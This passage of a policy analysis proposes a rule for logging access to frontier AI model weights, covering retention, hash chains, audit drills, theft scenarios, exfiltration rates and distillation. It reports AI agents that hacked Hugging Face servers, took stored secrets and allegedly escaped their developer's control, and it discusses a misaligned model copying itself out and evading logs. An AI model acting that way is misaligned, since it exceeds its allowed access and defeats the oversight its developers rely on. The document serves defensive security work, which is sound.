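### How long to keep it

The volume of logs made it hard for agencies to store them for 30 months. A developer keeping one record each time the weights are loaded would not have this problem. Ten years of records in the example would take up 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

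The retention period can therefore depend on how long the records might be useful. Stolen weights could turn up long after the theft, as Microsoft's signing key did. The draft adopts the Cyber Safety Review Board's formula for such keys, the active life plus two years. It also sets a minimum of 30 months, taken from M-21-31, for models that a developer quickly deletes or publishes.

The records should stay searchable for the whole retention period. Vought allowed agencies to move older logs into archives to save money, but archiving these records would save about a dollar a year.

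### Who holds the second copy

A second copy guards against an administrator who steals the weights and then edits the log, a risk that M-21-31 did not fully address.

The developer could give a full second copy of the logs to another internal team, to an outside company or to the government. An outside copy would be safest from a dishonest employee, but it would reveal how many models the developer was training and when. Under the draft, a separate internal team would keep the full copy on write-once storage, and an outside custodian would receive only hashes. RAND suggests sending logs over a one-way link to an isolated network, so that nobody on the sending side can change them afterward. The internal team could use the same arrangement.

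The hashes should form a chain. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) describes one for models that keep changing, in which each new hash covers both the model's current weights and the previous hash. The same method works for access records:

```
hash 1 = Hash(record 1)
hash 2 = Hash(record 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = Hash(record 3 + hash 2)
```

If an administrator edits record 4,000 in a hash-chained log of 10,000 records, every hash from the 4,000th onward changes. A custodian who holds only the original last hash can detect the edit by asking an auditor to recompute the chain. A custodian who received one 32-byte hash every hour would get 768 bytes a day and could not work out the records' contents from them.

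Hashes cannot restore an edited log, so the separate team needs a full copy. An administrator would also have up to an hour to edit new records before the next hash was sent, unless the second copy had already captured them. Nor can a hash show that a record was false from the start. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes the same weakness in its own system, which fails if an attacker can keep outputs out of the log or replace them with harmless ones.

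As a partial remedy, it suggests that other systems keep the hashes of ledger entries they have dealt with and periodically check that those entries still exist. For example, the software that assigns jobs to servers could keep the hash of every load record its jobs produced. To delete one of those records undetected, an administrator would then have to tamper with that software too.

### Who reads it

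The developer's security operations center (SOC) should read the log every day, and the engineers who run the weight storage should not check it themselves. Most of the checking can be automated. In the example, software would match each of the 10,000 daily loads to a deployment order. If 99.9 percent matched, analysts would have ten left to investigate.

Copies and direct reads by people need closer attention, but there should be few of them. At SL3, RAND recommends letting no more than 20 people copy the weights. Its experts disagreed about how far to restrict access in general, and some thought limiting it to a few dozen people was unnecessary or impractical. A developer that gives many more people access will have to review many more records.

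Many developers will want AI to help review the log, but they should not leave the job entirely to the model whose weights the log covers. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, and an insider should not be the only one checking the record of its own activity.

Outside access to the logs is harder to settle. Like M-26-14, the draft allows government requests only after a known or suspected compromise, because developers have more to lose from disclosure than agencies do. But a regulator with live access to every developer's log might notice the same intruder at two companies. Developers could get some of that benefit by sharing suspicious addresses and methods with each other, but not the logs themselves.

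When the government requests records, the developer should have 24 hours to provide them. The developer should rehearse this process to avoid the delays investigators faced after the 2024 agency breach.

### How to score compliance

Young's single grade hid partial progress, and Vought's percentages give every system equal weight. The draft uses three measures and does not combine them:

- **Coverage:** the share of registered copies that send complete records, with a separate figure for the developer's most capable models. An auditor would also search for unregistered copies, because a developer could otherwise improve its score by leaving them out.
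- **Explained access:** the share of events that the developer matched to an approval or investigated within a day.
- **Detection:** the share of planted accesses that the SOC found.

Coverage should be 100 percent for the developer's most capable models, since a thief needs only one unlogged copy. A lower figure could be acceptable for older models while the developer extends logging to them.

Developers could prepare with the checklists in CISA's Logging Reference Architecture. Zorz notes that private companies can also use these checklists. One includes the question of whether the organization would notice if its logging had degraded.

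### Testing the log with planted accesses

The detection score comes from a drill. Over a year, a small authorized team would access the weights 30 times without warning the SOC. An outside auditor would choose the times, accounts and files. Each access should look like a theft, for instance by copying weights to a server that has no approved use for them. The destination should be a locked machine inside the company so that the drill does not expose the weights. The SOC would succeed if, within 24 hours, it could name the account, the file, the destination and the amount of data.

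Parts of the drill have precedents. At SL4, RAND recommends running software inside the protected network that constantly tries to contact the internet, and having a human team look for ways to get data out. One expert told RAND that isolated classified networks tested this way had about 300 unintended communication events a year. Thiergart and colleagues also include tests of whether data can get out, but let each organization decide how often to run them. These tests mainly check the barriers around the weights, whereas the drill checks whether anyone notices when someone gets past them.

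Finding all 30 accesses would support, at 95 percent confidence, a detection rate of at least about 90 percent. If the SOC caught only 90 percent of such accesses, it would have about a 4 percent chance of finding all 30 (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042).

| Planted accesses found | Detection rate supported, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | At least about 90% |
| 29 of 30 | At least about 85% |
| 28 of 30 | At least about 80% |

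To support a detection rate of 99 percent, the security operations center (SOC) would have to detect all 299 of 299 tests, which is probably too many to run secretly.

The result applies only to accesses like those in the drill. A SOC might catch every engineer who copies a file and miss an administrator at the cloud provider. If the auditor divided the 30 accesses equally among three methods, a perfect score would support a detection rate of only about 74 percent for each. Planting 30 of each kind would be better, and the total of 90 a year is still fewer than two a week. The calculation also assumes the accesses are independent, so the team should spread them out. If it ran them all in one week, the SOC might catch the first and be on alert for the rest.

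A security operations center (SOC) could get a perfect detection score by flagging everything, so the developer should also report the SOC's false alarms. If the weights are loaded 10,000 times a day, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 100 false alerts daily, and analysts could miss real ones among them.

A thief might also pass off a real theft as a drill. To prevent this, the auditor could write the full schedule of drills in advance and give the regulator a hash of it. Afterward, anyone with the schedule could check whether an access was on it.

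Drills matter more here than they did for agencies because there are few real cases to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may be rare, or they may have gone undetected or undisclosed.

### Why it could work better than M-21-31

A rule for model weights would be narrower than M-21-31, which required 102 departments and agencies to log everything from laptops to mainframes. It would cover only the handful of companies that train frontier models, and they would log access to one class of file. According to a later RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights (the research ideas behind a model), developers can centralize weights on secured servers. The insights are much harder to contain because they also exist in code, documents and people's heads, so a log of access to weights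 would do little to protect them.

Developers can also afford the logging. Even the detailed log, at $600,000 a year, would cost the smallest covered company 0.12 percent of its revenue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Agencies had to wait for a budget cycle to buy storage, but a developer could start within weeks.

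### What could go wrong

The most basic problem is legal, because no American agency has the power over developers' logs that OMB has over federal agencies' logs. A voluntary rule could start sooner, for example in the standards companies are writing under the White House accord, but a company could drop it whenever it became inconvenient. A lasting rule needs legislation or a state regulator willing to use its existing powers. New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to write a similar rule under the RAISE Act.

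Developers will object that the log contains trade secrets, and a competitor could indeed learn from it how often a company trains models and how many servers it uses. Giving the custodian only hashes would address most of this concern. The auditor would still need to see real records, but could read them on the developer's premises, with code names in place of model names. After a suspected theft, the government would see more, and the law should bar it from publishing the records or using them for other purposes.

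The log could also help a thief, because it would show where every copy of the weights is and which accounts can open it. That is a good reason to restrict who can read the log, as M-21-31 did, and to protect it about as well as the weights. It is also a reason not to pool every developer's log in one government database, which would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. However, a thief who got deep enough into the company could probably find a similar list without the log, because a developer needs to know where its copies are anyway.

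Programs will produce nearly all of the records, which could hide the few that people produce. Sorting the records by account type is easy but would not be enough, since the SolarWinds attackers used programs' credentials. RAND's approach at SL4 is to define a small set of well-understood behaviors and raise an alert about anything else. This suits weights better than it suits a whole agency, because a server that loads a model does the same thing every time. AI agents will make this approach harder because they act less predictably than ordinary programs. Thiergart and colleagues propose running AI-generated experiments outside the systems that hold the weights, which would keep much of that activity out of the log.

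Employees may object to being monitored. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether it is feasible to monitor staff in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. A log of access to one kind of company file is less intrusive than the broader monitoring they consider, but developers would still need legal advice before linking records to named people.

Finally, a developer could comply on paper by writing policies and turning on the log but never reading it. Audits can miss this, as EPA's good score for preventing data loss showed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits that would cover a developer's information security, and warns that the number of qualified auditors would have to grow quickly. The drill makes this kind of compliance harder because a developer that never reads its log will miss the planted accesses. The regulator should base any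 penalties mainly on the drill results and on whether the developer fixes the problems they reveal. It should not punish a first bad result too harshly, or developers will press their auditors for easy drills.

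## Testing the rule against ways of stealing weights

The draft rule would reliably record only three of the seven kinds of theft below, and even those could be over before anyone read the log. Most of the gaps need other controls, though a few come from mistakes in the draft that a regulator could easily fix.

The table assumes that the developer follows the draft and has no other protections. The last column lists controls that would narrow each gap. A real thief would probably combine several of these theft methods.

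| Theft | Would a record exist? | Would it look abnormal? | Would anyone see it in time? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Yes, under someone else's name | Usually, if the thief makes an unapproved copy | Only with an immediate alert | Two-person approval, outbound data limits |
| Employee with valid access | Yes | Perhaps not, if it resembles normal work | Unlikely | Two-person approval, tools that never hand over the files |
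| AI agent with valid credentials | Yes | Hard to tell, because agents' work varies | Perhaps not, because agents work quickly | Narrow, short-lived permissions; a person approves copies |
| Intruder who controls the logging system | Perhaps | An edited record would, but a false one might not | Only if someone compares separate records | Outside copy of the log, hardware protection for it |
| Compromised cloud provider or supplier | Only if the provider's records are honest | Perhaps not | Unlikely | Keys the provider cannot use, reviewed and signed code |
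| Copying from memory after a permitted load | Only of the load | No | No | Hardware protection, outbound data limits |
| Physical theft | No | A missing drive may look like a broken one | Perhaps at the next inventory | Encryption, two-person rule on site, tamper protection |

### Thieves with working accounts

The log works best against an outsider with stolen credentials. Suppose someone takes over the account of R. Haddad, the invented engineer in the draft's sample record, and copies Model A to a server that has never held it. The record would show the account, file and destination, and its approval field would be empty, so software could raise an alarm at once.

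The thief would be harder to spot if they took over the account of a program that loads the model thousands of times a day. Investigators could also lose time by suspecting Haddad, so they should start with the session and the source machine. Two-person approval would force the thief to compromise a second account. RAND also recommends requiring physical security keys to log in to anything that can reach the weights, because they make a stolen password much less useful.

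If Haddad is the thief, the record is accurate but may look like ordinary work. A colleague who trusts Haddad may approve the copy with few questions. It would be safer for people to work with the weights through tools that don't give them access to the files themselves, as RAND recommends at SL3.

Colleagues may notice things that a log cannot show. RAND cites a Defense Department report that found people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. A developer therefore needs an easy way for staff to report concerns.

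A weight access log would not help against insiders who never touch the weights. For example, an OpenAI engineer faces charges of secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to the Associated Press's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some research ideas can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

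An AI agent with valid credentials would also leave records, but analysts may struggle to tell whether its behavior is normal. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a case that shows how this could go wrong. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out.

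The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Stored secrets often include passwords and keys, so an agent that had taken some could appear in a weight access log under an account nobody had given it.

OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs, and researchers say there were warning signs two months before the attack (International Business Times, *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July*, 2026). California has since sued the company, alleging that agents escaped its control more than 80 times (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's admission suggests that its problem was partly slow reaction,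 which more logging would not have fixed.

A developer should give each agent its own account, with permissions that expire when the job ends, and require a person to approve any copying of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would also allow only tested and signed code to run on the systems that hold weights. An agent could still write new code, but could not run it on those systems until it had been tested and signed.

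### When someone else controls the records

The draft's second copy and chain of hashes would reveal an intruder's edits or deletions, but only when someone checks them. The draft sets how often the custodian receives a hash but not how often anyone compares the two copies of the log. Software should compare them at least every hour.

Access that was never logged is harder to detect. The developer could compare the log with the list of jobs its scheduling software has started. If the software started 10,000 loads and the log contains 9,999, someone should look for the missing one. A thief who avoided the scheduler would leave no mismatch between the two, so the developer should also compare the log with network records. Different teams should run these systems, because an administrator in charge of all of them could make the records agree.

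A cloud provider creates a similar problem, because it controls the machines that run the developer's software. Someone inside the provider might be able to copy the weights without going through anything the developer logs. The draft requires the provider to supply its own access records, but these are least reliable when the provider itself has been broken into. When Microsoft's signing key was stolen, customers had no logs of their own that could have shown the theft.

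A compromised software supplier could get past the log in another way. Under the draft rule, the log would record each program's version, so a malicious update would appear as a new version. But if the developer had approved the update, as Orion's users did, the change would look normal. Reviewing code before it can access the weights would help more than logging its version.

At SL3, RAND recommends that no outside service have access to the weights. It also suspects that ordinary cloud services cannot provide the isolation it recommends at SL4. These recommendations would be very restrictive for developers that depend on rented data centers. A more practical first step is to keep the decryption keys where the cloud provider cannot use them, though this will not protect weights that a server has already decrypted.

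Sharing weights with outsiders is also risky. RAND cites leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, at least one of which was among the best available at the time. Both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders. A developer's log would show the approved transfer but nothing the recipient did afterward. The rule should therefore require anyone who receives unreleased weights to keep the same kind of log.

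### Thefts that leave no access record

The draft's most serious gap is probably that it doesn't cover copying from memory. After a permitted load, the server's memory holds the weights in a usable form, and the draft requires no further records. If an intruder on that server copied them, the log would show only a normal record of an approved program loading an approved model.

Confidential computing could protect the weights at this stage by keeping them encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The chip would run only approved code and release only the model's answers. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

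Hardware protection still had gaps in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues note that some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor, and that manufacturers do not design commercial chips to resist physical attacks. A regulator could not reasonably require full hardware protection yet, but it could set a date for doing so. Until then, a limit on outbound data is the best defense, because a thief still has to get the copy out of the building.

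A thief could also steal the weights by taking a drive from a rack. This would not create an access record, and data centers replace broken drives so often that one missing drive might not worry anyone. The draft's registry lists every copy, but somebody has to check that each one is still there. Software could do this daily and send an alert when a copy stops responding, much as M-21-31 required an alert when logging stopped.

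Encryption makes a stolen drive nearly useless if the keys are stored elsewhere. A running server is a more valuable target because it has already decrypted the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose that two authorized people be present whenever anyone is near such machines, and that the chips detect tampering and possibly erase their data in response.

### A theft can finish before the review

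Even a perfect record may come too late. The draft gives the SOC a day to investigate unexplained events, but the time needed to copy a 1-terabyte model depends on the speed of the connection:

```
1 terabyte = 8,000,000 megabits

At 100 megabits a second:    80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours
At 1,000 megabits a second:   8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours
```

A SOC that reviewed the log the next day could find a full record of a theft that was already over. It could still pass the draft's drill, which allows 24 hours to identify each planted access. The regulator should shorten that limit to one hour for copies and require software to block any unapproved copy without waiting for an analyst.

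The draft has another timing flaw. Each record includes the amount of data read, which the system cannot determine until the read ends, so a 22-hour copy might create no record until it had finished. The rule should require one record when a read starts and another when it ends. In the earlier example of 10,000 loads a day, this would increase the log from 20 to 40 megabytes a day, which would still cost almost nothing to store.

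Compression makes the problem worse. The next table includes the compressed, 250-gigabyte version of the model, which a thief might find nearly as useful as the full version, and a hypothetical limit of 2.3 megabits a second on all outbound data.

| Outbound speed | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 250 GB | Data lost in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 450 GB |
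| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 45 GB |
| 2.3 megabits a second | 40 days | 10 days | 1 GB |

If the security operations center (SOC) took an hour to respond, a thief could copy the whole compressed model at 1 gigabit a second, or 18 percent of it at 100 megabits a second. With the limit in place, a thief could copy only about 10 percent even if the SOC took a full day to respond.

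*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that such limits are attractive because, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than that by any method. The limit also works when the log fails, so it would help in most of the cases in the table, including copying from memory. It would not stop someone from carrying out a drive.

The limit has to cover total outbound data, because a thief could split a copy across many connections. RAND suggests capping yearly output at a figure such as 5 percent of the size of the weights, which would be 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. But RAND thinks a quarter of the compressed model might be dangerous, and that is only 62.5 gigabytes, which a thief could take in 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to base the cap on an effective size at least ten times smaller than the actual one. This would reduce the cap to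 5 gigabytes a year, and the same theft would take more than 12 years.

These limits are much easier to apply to storage and research systems than to servers that answer customers. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a data center serving a model often sends and receives hundreds of gigabytes a day, and a thief could hide weights in that traffic. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether output limits were worth the burden on legitimate users.

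Some researchers are trying to reduce that cost. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text for the customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking that each response is one the model would plausibly have produced. It estimates that this check could increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days. Both ideas need more testing in large commercial systems. Anthropic described its outbound limits as preliminary when it announced them in May 2025.

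### Ten false alarms a day

An immediate alert helps only if analysts take it seriously. If software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the 10,000 daily loads, it raises ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If there is one theft a year and the software flags it, 1 in 3,651 alerts is real.

At 20 minutes each, the alerts would take the SOC a little over three hours a day, which is manageable. But analysts who have dismissed thousands of harmless alerts may well dismiss the real one too, as happened at the government organization in CISA's 2026 test.

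A second check could reduce the number of alerts, for example by looking for an unusual amount of data leaving the server soon after the load. If this check cleared 99 percent of the false alarms, only about 37 a year would remain. But if it also missed one real theft in five, it would be better to use it to rank alerts than to dismiss them. Analysts could respond immediately to alerts flagged by both checks and look at the rest within a day.

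Developers could also plant a fake copy of the weights that nobody has a reason to open. Almost any access to it would be suspicious, so it should produce few false alarms. RAND includes this idea at SL3 but notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective. A careful thief may recognize the fake, and an employee who knows which copy is real will ignore it. But a fake copy costs little and might catch an outsider who is searching the network.

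### Distillation leaves no trace in the log

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company can collect those outputs from a rival's model by sending it many questions through customer accounts. The company never accesses the rival's weights, so a weight access log would show only the weights being loaded as usual to serve customers.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory about "industrial-scale" distillation by companies based in China, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, but they object to companies using it to extract restricted capabilities from American models.

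The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024. It says the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists the models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests.

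The evidence for such claims is mainly in customer records. Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would miss much of this activity. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across different platforms as well as accounts, so even a developer that examined all its own accounts together might see only part of a campaign.

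RAND recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all users, not just within each account. Developers could also check customers' identities more carefully and share details of fraudulent accounts with each other. These measures don't belong in a rule on logging access to weights. Records of customers' queries are far larger than the weight access log and contain private conversations, so they need a separate rule with shorter retention and stronger privacy protections.

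A distilled model imitates the original and may lack some of its abilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of these models may not hold up over time. A thief who takes the weights gets the original model, so the weights still need guarding even though models can be distilled.

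The weight access log could still help if a rival released a suspiciously similar model. An unexplained copy in the log would suggest that the weights were stolen, while a clean log and thousands of fraudulent accounts would suggest distillation. A clean log would not rule out theft, though, because a thief might have copied the weights from a server's memory without creating a log entry.

### What a log offers after a theft

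A developer cannot undo the theft of its weights, but the log is still useful afterward, mainly for working out what the thief took.

Suppose a developer has 12 unreleased models and learns that an intruder spent three weeks in its network. Without a log, it would have to assume that the intruder took all 12. A log might let it establish that the intruder copied 45 gigabytes of one compressed model before software cut the connection, which would be a serious loss but much smaller than losing every model. The developer could also use the log to find out how the intruder reached the files and close that route before training a more capable model.

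The log would be less reliable for identifying the thief. Investigators could use it to trace the copy to an account, a machine and a session, which may be enough to identify an employee. To identify an outsider, they would also need network records and intelligence from other sources, and they might still be unable to tell which government was responsible. The log can also clear innocent people. If the copy was made through Haddad's account but from a machine Haddad has never used, investigators have a good reason to look for someone else.

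Employees who know that the developer records every access may also be less willing to steal. RAND recommends telling staff about the monitoring for this reason, while keeping some security systems hidden from most of them. Monitoring will not deter anyone who knows that nobody reads the log. It probably deters an employee with a career to lose more than a foreign intelligence officer whom no American court can reach.

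Government officials could use an early warning to look for the stolen model, alert other developers to the thief's methods and prepare for what the model can do. But the draft only lets the government request records after a suspected theft. It does not require the developer to report one, so officials might never know to ask. California's reporting duty would cover a theft only after someone had been hurt.

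RAND advises developers to report even suspected severe breaches to law enforcement. The rule should require a first report within 24 hours of a credible suspicion, stating which models and how much data were involved, if known. The developer could correct the details later. By the time it was certain of a theft, the thief could have been using the model for weeks.
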